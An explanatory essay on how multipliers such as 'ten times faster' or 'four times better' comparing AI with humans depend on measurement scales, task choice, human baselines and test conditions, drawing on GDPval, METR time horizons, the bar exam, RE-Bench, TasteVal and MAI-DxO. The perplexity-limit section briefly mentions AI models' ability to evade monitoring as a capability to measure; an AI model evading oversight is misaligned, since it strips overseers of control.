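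An AI can meaningfully be called ten times faster than a human because time is measured on a ratio scale. Bostrom imagined that a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That speedup applies only to thinking, so if the thesis needed a chemical reaction that takes a week, the reaction would still take a week.

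The size of a collective intelligence can be measured by counting its minds, but ten times as many minds rarely do ten times as much work. Ten copies of a translation program can translate ten manuals in the time one copy needs for one, but ten copies of a theorem prover may not finish a proof any sooner than one copy if each step depends on the last. A multiplier for a collective is well defined if it refers to finished work, but using the number of copies instead is misleading.

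Quality has no obvious unit. Bostrom explained it by comparing humans with other animals, which differ from us in what they can do at all. In 1993 the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, no speed multiplier can express the difference between a dog and a person. One could count the problems each can solve, but the count would depend on the list of problems, which is again difficult to choose.

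### A hundred times faster, and about as good

*GDPval*, a test of office work that OpenAI published in September 2025, measured speed, cost and quality on the same tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn real work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks. For a public subset of 220, other experts in the same occupation ranked the AI's product against the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

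The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI also said in its announcement that AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts.

The quality result can't be converted into a multiplier because the scale is ordinal. Graders recorded which product was better but not by how much, so an AI that won every comparison might be only slightly better each time. Graders also agreed with one another in only 71 percent of cases.

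The speed result is on a ratio scale but leaves out most of the work. It divides the time a professional reported needing, 404 minutes on average, by the time the AI took to produce a file. Nobody checks the file in this calculation, and nobody repairs it. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated what would happen if an expert reviewed the AI's product and, whenever it was worse than a human's, did the task without AI:

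speedup = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

The speedup is H / (M + R + (1 − w)H), where H is the human's time, M the AI's time, R the review time (109 minutes on average) and w the share of comparisons the AI wins. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this is about 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 246), or 1.12.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup, file only | Speedup with review and rework | Cost saving, file only | Cost saving with review and rework |
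|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 5,172x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1,265x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 480x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 474x | 1.18x |

GPT-4o has the largest multipliers when only producing the file is counted, but using it would have slowed the experts down. Better models took longer, so the headline figure fell as the AI became more useful. The trend continued in December 2025, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons, at more than 11 times their speed. If review still took as long as it did here, even an AI that won every comparison and finished instantly would give a speedup of only 404/109, or 3.7.

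The formula is probably too harsh on the AI, because an expert would often correct a weak draft rather than start again. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 products that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". The formula also ignores the time somebody would spend reviewing a human's work. But it leaves out the harm from disasters and the work of explaining the task. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. GDPval's requests contain the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their length.

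### Ten times the time horizon

METR instead measured the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate.

To calculate it, METR first pays skilled programmers to do a set of software tasks as fast as they can. (They are contractors new to the code, not the people who maintain it.) The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

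probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is ½ for a task of length h. The formula has the same form as the one for chess ratings, with the task in place of the opponent.

A time horizon is a length of time, so one AI's horizon can be ten times another's, but it is hard to say what that means. If β is 0.6, which is close to what METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply, an AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a human one hour, and an AI with a ten-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time. With ten times the horizon, the second AI succeeds 1.6 times as often and fails 40 percent as often.

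It also doesn't follow that the second AI works for ten hours or works faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty. On tasks they can complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans. Converting a horizon into a speedup for researchers would also require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output (METR, 2026).

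Tenfold steps are not all equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from how many AIs failed at it and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are "10x". Like Celsius, their difficulty scale has no true zero, so it can show that one step is bigger than another but not that one AI is ten times as able.

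Over the whole range, human time was still a good guide to difficulty, and METR's chart closely matched a plot of Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of ability. But the ratio of two task lengths is not a ratio of abilities. Lee calculated that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because GPT-5 managed tasks that take humans about three hours and GPT-2 managed tasks that take them about two seconds. He rightly put "harder" in quotation marks, since the figure compares only the lengths of the tasks.

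### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

By early 2026, horizon estimates had become very uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Even if that figure were exact, Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 2.3 to 29 times as long.

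The interval widened because METR had few long tasks, with none over about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data gave little basis for an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The choice of tasks and curve also affected the measured horizon. METR (2026) found that excluding publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change credited the model with more successes. The fitted curve had become steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

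Ratios between models can also change even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4.

The growth trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

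METR published a new version in November 2026. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update included much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, AIs had to design new tests for METR's researchers, who rated the designs on a scale that includes "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar". Newer models moved from the first rating to the second within a year. This is clear progress, but the scale is ordinal, so the ratings can't show whether it was twofold or tenfold.

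Horizons measured on a company's own work are much shorter than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published for their internal tasks. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The gap shows how risky it is to apply a horizon to another kind of work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because real tasks are messier than METR's.

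### Perfect scores, wrong answer keys and unsolved problems

Even a metric with a true zero can stop giving useful ratios when the AI gets very good. If humans answer 95 of 100 questions correctly, no AI can give more than about 1.05 times as many right answers. If we count errors instead, an AI that makes none is infinitely better, but a perfect score on one test doesn't show that. An AI that makes no errors on 50 questions could still have a true error rate of almost 6 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence). If humans get 10 percent wrong, the AI might be less than twice as good by that measure.

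The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose an AI works through 100 difficult physics calculations and graders mark ten of its answers wrong. They then recheck the ten and find that eight were right and the human solutions in the key were wrong. The AI's measured error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, though the AI hasn't changed. An accuracy multiplier would compare the AI with people like those who wrote the key, some of whom made mistakes that the AI did not.

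Errors like these pull multipliers towards 1. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee. Suppose the official answer is wrong for that share of a test's questions, humans truly get 10 percent of the questions wrong, and an AI gets 1 percent wrong. If neither ever gives the wrong official answer, their measured error rates are about 16 and 7.4 percent, so a true factor of ten appears as 2.1. People who share the misconceptions of whoever wrote the answer key would score better than this, and could outscore the AI.

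If no human has solved a problem, the ratio of AI to human performance has a denominator of zero. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems has this difficulty by design. A single solution by an AI would make the ratio infinite, even though people might have solved the same problem with another year's work. METR has a milder version of the difficulty. When none of its programmers finishes a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take them, so the ratio depends partly on a guess.

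Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that such problems will become normal as AI passes the best humans. He imagines people in 1970 evaluating chess programs by having grandmasters grade the moves. This would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other, but most work has no such contest.

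In medicine, for example, an AI might detect a cancer on a scan on which no doctor can see anything. If doctors' judgements are the standard, this counts as a false alarm and lowers the AI's score. A visible tumour may develop a year later, but somebody would have to go back and check. Treatment advice is even harder to score, because a doctor who thinks the AI's advice is wrong won't follow it, and nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

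Manheim's argument applies most directly to metrics based on expert opinion, including GDPval's comparisons, where a product loses if the grader can't recognise its merits. It is weaker where checking a result is easier than producing it. A mathematician can verify a proof that no human could have found, and a bridge can be judged by whether it stands. But even objective outcomes can have limits. Manheim points out that self-driving cars obey speed limits, so accident statistics can't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

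### Perplexity as a yardstick

This became a practical question in November 2026 because OpenAI wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on for N tokens, then

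loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits on AI intelligence in a post on November 30. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed that a company show its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argued that the rules must be shared, because otherwise cautious companies would fall behind. The post did not specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce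 it.

Perplexity, like IQ, is a poor basis for multipliers, though OpenAI probably didn't intend that point when it compared the two. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have a perplexity above 1, and nobody knows how far above. Suppose a model's perplexity falls from 3 to 2, a factor of 1.5. If the lowest possible perplexity for that text were 1.9, the model's avoidable loss (its log perplexity minus the lowest possible log perplexity) would have shrunk by a factor of about nine.

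Perplexity also doesn't measure how far an AI's abilities are from a person's. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, which could do few jobs. A perplexity limit could still be useful as a number that companies promise not to cross, but it wouldn't show how much smarter than people an AI at that limit would be.

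Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures and published Anthropic's too. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

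One is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some of the evidence, with each model's capability on an index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
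| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but only third in capability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that once there was a limit, companies could shift the number by changing how they put the training together or format the evaluation. They would also have a reason to work more on reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't restrict and which could be more dangerous. Even without such changes, companies are hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the values.

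The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because both would use more than one measure. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the speedup is the most natural one to express as a multiplier, because it compares the pace of the same research with and without AI.

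## Better than which humans?

Changing the people in the comparison can produce a tenfold multiplier even when the tasks and the metric stay the same. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a small experiment that shows this. METR's staff took several recent problems from one of their own software projects and recorded how long the project's maintainers needed to solve them. They gave the same problems to outside contractors. According to METR, its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But the contractors were new to the project, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

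| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 |
| Change a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 |
| Second half of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |
| All four | 35 minutes | 356 minutes | 10.2 |

A company whose AI was only as fast as the maintainers could therefore compare it with the contractors and advertise it as "5 to 18x faster than professional programmers", or as "10x faster" on the four problems together.

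The comparison covered only four problems and was slightly uneven. The contractor's solution to the second problem still needed changes before anyone could use it, so the true ratio there is probably higher. The third contractor worked on a slightly different version of the problem.

The ratio would also shrink on longer tasks. The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every problem, including the one that took a maintainer four times as long as the others. They probably spent much of the extra time learning their way around the project, since they often didn't know the tools it used. If that takes 80 minutes, a newcomer needs 17 times as long for a 5-minute task, but only 1.2 times as long for an eight-hour one. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar objection to applying the 5-to-18 range to big projects.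 Someone new to a month-long project might need two months, or six in an especially tricky field, but hardly 5 to 18.

Another of METR's checks fits this explanation. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four bugs estimated at under 15 minutes. Two bugs estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours.

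METR also tested three AI models from 2024 on problems from its own project. Their success rates were roughly in line with the contractors' times, but much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. In about 30 attempts, none of the models added the comments to the ten files, which takes a maintainer less than five minutes. METR concluded that its time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone new to a project. An AI with a "one-hour horizon" can do what takes a newcomer an hour, which may take an insider only a few minutes.

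### GPT-4 and the February bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) later compared the same score, 298 out of 400, with the scores of different groups of people and found several other percentiles.

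OpenAI gave no source for its figure, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a chart "generally available online", and Martínez found that a percentile near 90 matched charts for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score was about 264 points for the February group, compared with 282 for the July group.

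| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-timers' scores. Martínez assumed a bell curve with the official average of 287.6 points. To find its standard deviation σ, he used

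σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark in New York, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of people who failed would fall. On the resulting curve, 62 of every 100 first-timers score below GPT-4, and 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beats 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45 percent. (The article's abstract gives 48 percent.)

The last row is the most relevant to a claim about how GPT-4 compared with lawyers, although passing an exam is not the same as practising law. The essay figures are the least certain because GPT-4's graders had no official marking scheme and compared its essays with sample answers whose own scores were unknown. The true percentile could be higher or lower. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their disagreement doesn't change the main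 point that one score can be higher than those of nine out of ten people in one group and fewer than half of another.

### What 115 human baselines left out

Problems with human baselines extend beyond the bar exam. In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between humans and AI reliably, even though people often use such baselines to call a model "super-human". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists some of the widespread faults: samples that were small or made up of people who were easy to recruit, humans and models answering different sets of questions, and results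 reported without uncertainty estimates.

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist that covers how researchers design a baseline, carry it out and report it. A similar list for one field is part of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to state

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
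- how they performed, and why the developer chose a summary other than the average, if it did
- what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's
- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what the developer used instead.

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) describes a baseline that meets most of these requirements. It came from 300 senior medical students in the Chinese province of Shandong, all of whom had completed formal training in psychiatry. Under supervision, they answered questions from the same 1,737-question test as the models. The researchers randomly assigned about 35 questions to each student, so that six students answered each question. A model that beats this baseline has done better than advanced students from one province, but has not been compared with practising psychiatrists.

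The request to justify any summary other than the average matters because the choice of summary can greatly change the human score. The Shandong researchers took the share of students who got each question right and averaged it over the test. If that share were 60 percent on every question, the human score would be 60 percent. Counting a question as solved when at least one of the six students got it right would raise the score to 99.6 percent, assuming the students' answers were independent.

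ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the visual puzzles on which o3 did well in 2024. Its leaderboard lists a panel of humans at 100 percent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this means at least two people solved all or part of each puzzle, usually out of nine or ten who tried it. On average 4.8 people did, so a typical person scored at most 53 percent. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85 percent, which is 0.85 times the panel's score and 1.6 times the typical person's. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100 percent.

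Requiring two successes doesn't guarantee that a puzzle is easy for people, either. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, at least two people in a random group of nine will solve it about 26 percent of the time. A designer who tests many such puzzles and keeps the ones that pass will end up with some that most people can't solve.

### The average adult

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes comparing AI with ordinary adults. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. An AI and a large sample of people would take the same tests of each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished upper secondary school. The sample is broad in order to capture the range of human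 abilities, but it is limited to educated adults because the tests are also meant to predict how an AI will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and growing up.

The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the AI beats in each faculty. This avoids the problem of scales without a true zero, because percentiles only require ranking people. It also shows weaknesses that a single average would hide. But percentiles stop at 100, so a profile can't show how far ahead of everybody an AI is.

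Burnell and colleagues expect an AI that beats the median person in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Most adults would not meet this standard, even though it is meant to represent the average adult, because someone who is above the median in memory may be below it in social cognition. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but still a minority.

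Romero and colleagues chose an even broader group, the population of the whole world. Nobody can give every new test to a random sample of humanity, so they tried to estimate the results. They started with questions from five sources for which human results already exist, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5. Language models also received the question, a description of the people who had taken the test and the share who had answered correctly, and estimated the share p of the world's population that would answer correctly. The formula

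L = −log_B(p)

turns this share into a difficulty level L. If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1 and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3.

To test the estimates, Romero and colleagues gave the language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR the average error was only 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, which pupils in many countries take, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at between 0.5 and 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so by this measure the language models' adjustments made the estimates worse. Going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger step,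 and no worldwide sample exists to check it against.

The method showed that equal steps on the original scales were far from equal in difficulty for people. The scales' designers had assumed a base of 10 throughout, but the estimated base was about 32 for volume (how much material a question involves), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. Going up two levels therefore reduces the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000 for volume and about 26 for knowledge, while for comprehension the share hardly changes. On the social cognition scale, questions with higher ratings came out easier, probably because there were too few of them.

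If better data can fix these problems, such a scale would let researchers compare an AI with humanity even on tests that no human has taken. But it would measure how rare an ability is among humans, not how many times better the AI performs, so an AI that solves a problem only one person in a thousand can solve isn't a thousand times better than the average person.

An average over everybody can also be too easy to beat, because it includes people who would never do the task or who do it badly. In safety claims for self-driving cars, for example, the average driver's record includes the crashes of drunk drivers. For specialised work, the average adult is of little use as a baseline. Most people can't write a legal contract, so an AI's multiplier over them would be enormous but irrelevant to a law firm.

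### Professionals, and the best of them

Professionals are the natural baseline for most claims about work, because a firm deciding whether to use an AI would otherwise pay a professional. METR's contractors and maintainers show that "professional" still needs a definition. The best human is a better baseline for claims that AI can do what no person can, or for fields such as mathematics, where one person's proof is enough for everyone. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In the Atari games, Rainbow did well against the usual reference player but badly against the world records.

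*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) uses a baseline between a typical professional and the best human. It tests how well an AI plans experiments in AI research. The AI proposes an experiment, a separate AI writes and runs the code, and the first AI reads the results and decides what to try next. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford to do the same job, with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

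The multiplier compares how much computing time the AI and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours and the AI reached it after 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, about 32 times as much.

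Jaffe and Sherburn say that the multiplier depends on how skilled their experts were. It also depends on how many there were, because the best of a larger group is usually better. Suppose that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that about two thirds of experts are between half and twice as efficient as a typical one. With three experts per task, which is TasteVal's average, the best will typically be 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert. An AI with a multiplier of 2.3 over the best of three would then compare with other baselines as follows.

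| Baseline | Multiplier of the same AI |
|---|---|
| A typical expert | 4.1 |
| The best of 3 experts | 2.3 |
| The best of 10 | 1.4 |
| The best of 100 | 0.7 |

The spread is hypothetical, but some effect of this kind is unavoidable. TasteVal's confidence interval reflects variation between tasks and between runs, not how the result might have differed with other experts. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues avoid using the best person in their sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

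Choosing the best attempt on each task can also create a baseline that no single person could match. Suppose one researcher needs 10 hours for the first task and 40 for the second, while another needs 40 and 10. Each takes 50 hours for both tasks, but the best attempts add up to 20 hours. An AI that takes 25 hours is twice as fast as either researcher but slower than the baseline. That baseline is reasonable if an employer could give each task to the right specialist, but too strict if the claim is about replacing one person.

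A team is the only realistic baseline for work that no individual does alone, such as building an operating system, but someone has to decide how to count the team's time. If ten people finish a job in an hour and an AI also takes an hour, the AI is equally fast by the clock but ten times as productive per hour of labour. A team also shouldn't be credited with every task that at least one of its members can do. On the evaluation tasks in the first ARC puzzle set, the average online worker scored 64 percent, while 99 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of ten workers. A real team of ten would reach 99 percent only if it could always tell which member was right.

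### Pay, effort and practice

Even a well-chosen group can perform below its ability. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Using the same method it uses for AI, METR calculated that the contractors had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, far below the eight or so one might expect from the hours they were paid for. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, partly because contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. An AI with a 12-hour horizon would have eight times the contractors' measured horizon, but only 1.5 times the expected one.

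METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths, which avoids this problem but creates the opposite error, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and a third, who would have needed eight, gives up. Leaving out the third person lowers the geometric mean from 2.5 hours to 1.4. The task then looks shorter than it is, and an AI that completes it looks less capable.

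Participants in ARC-AGI-2's human test received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved during a 90-minute session. They could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles quickly, so their scores may underestimate what they could have done with more patience.

Practice matters most on short tasks. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose a contractor takes ten minutes, five of them on the instructions, and an AI takes one. The AI is ten times as fast as the contractor but only five times as fast as someone who does the task every day and can skip the instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to reduce this kind of disadvantage by paying each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the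 relevant field before starting. Without that preparation, the experts would probably have done worse and the AI's multiplier would have been higher.

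## Under what conditions do the human and the machine work?

TasteVal's experts were given time to read up, which changed the conditions of the test but not the people who took it. Besides the information, tools, time, money, attempts and help each side has, a claim may have to state whether opponents can adapt to the machine and, for a self-driving car, the road types and weather. Researchers often have good reasons to restrict one side, such as preventing cheating, but a restriction can change the multiplier severalfold and sometimes changes who wins.

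### Two hours or thirty-two

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research engineering. The benchmark has seven open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. Each comes with a simple working solution, which scores 0, and a strong solution by METR, which scores 1. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

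| Total time for each side | Best agents' score divided by the experts' score |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | about 4 |
| 8 hours | slightly below 1 |
| 32 hours | about 0.5 |

The *AI Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the first and last of these results. The multiplier falls by a factor of eight from the first to the last, although the problems, people and agents are the same.

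The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results early. The experts probably spent much of the first two hours getting familiar with the task. The simple solution scores 0, so the human score in the denominator is very small until the experts improve on it. With more time, the experts kept finding improvements, while the agents gained less and less. The 32 hours were the total over several attempts, of which only the best counted, so the last row also reflects how much each side gained from starting again.

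In 2024, someone could have cited RE-Bench to claim that AI was "ten times faster", "four times better" or "half as good". The results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer agents keep making progress for much longer. The two models tested in RE-Bench had time horizons of well under an hour on METR's software tasks, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best experts even with a limit of 40 hours. That test covers only the planning of experiments, but it shows that a long time limit no longer guarantees that humans win.

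### Doctors without books or colleagues

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, could solve up to 85 percent of a set of difficult medical cases. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, called this "more than four times higher" than the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

The test behind the claim, from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), simulates consultations using 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The physician or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers only what the physician or AI asks. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model invents a plausible result, because "not available"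 would reveal that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 is enough to count as correct because the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor, for example, keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, one version of the system diagnosed 79.9 percent of the cases correctly. The "four times" figure comes from comparing this with the 19.9 percent averaged by 21 physicians, all generalists. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the system's figure covers all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full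 set.

The multiplier also depends on how much the system may spend on tests.

| Who diagnoses | Correct | Multiplier over the physicians | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | 1 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | 2.5 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 3.9 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | 4.0 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | 4.1 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels together | 85.5% | 4.3 | $7,184 |

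Most of the advantage in accuracy came from o3, and the panel mainly saved money. The version that scored 85 percent spent 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians. It still spent less per correct diagnosis, about $8,400 compared with $14,900, because the physicians were wrong much more often.

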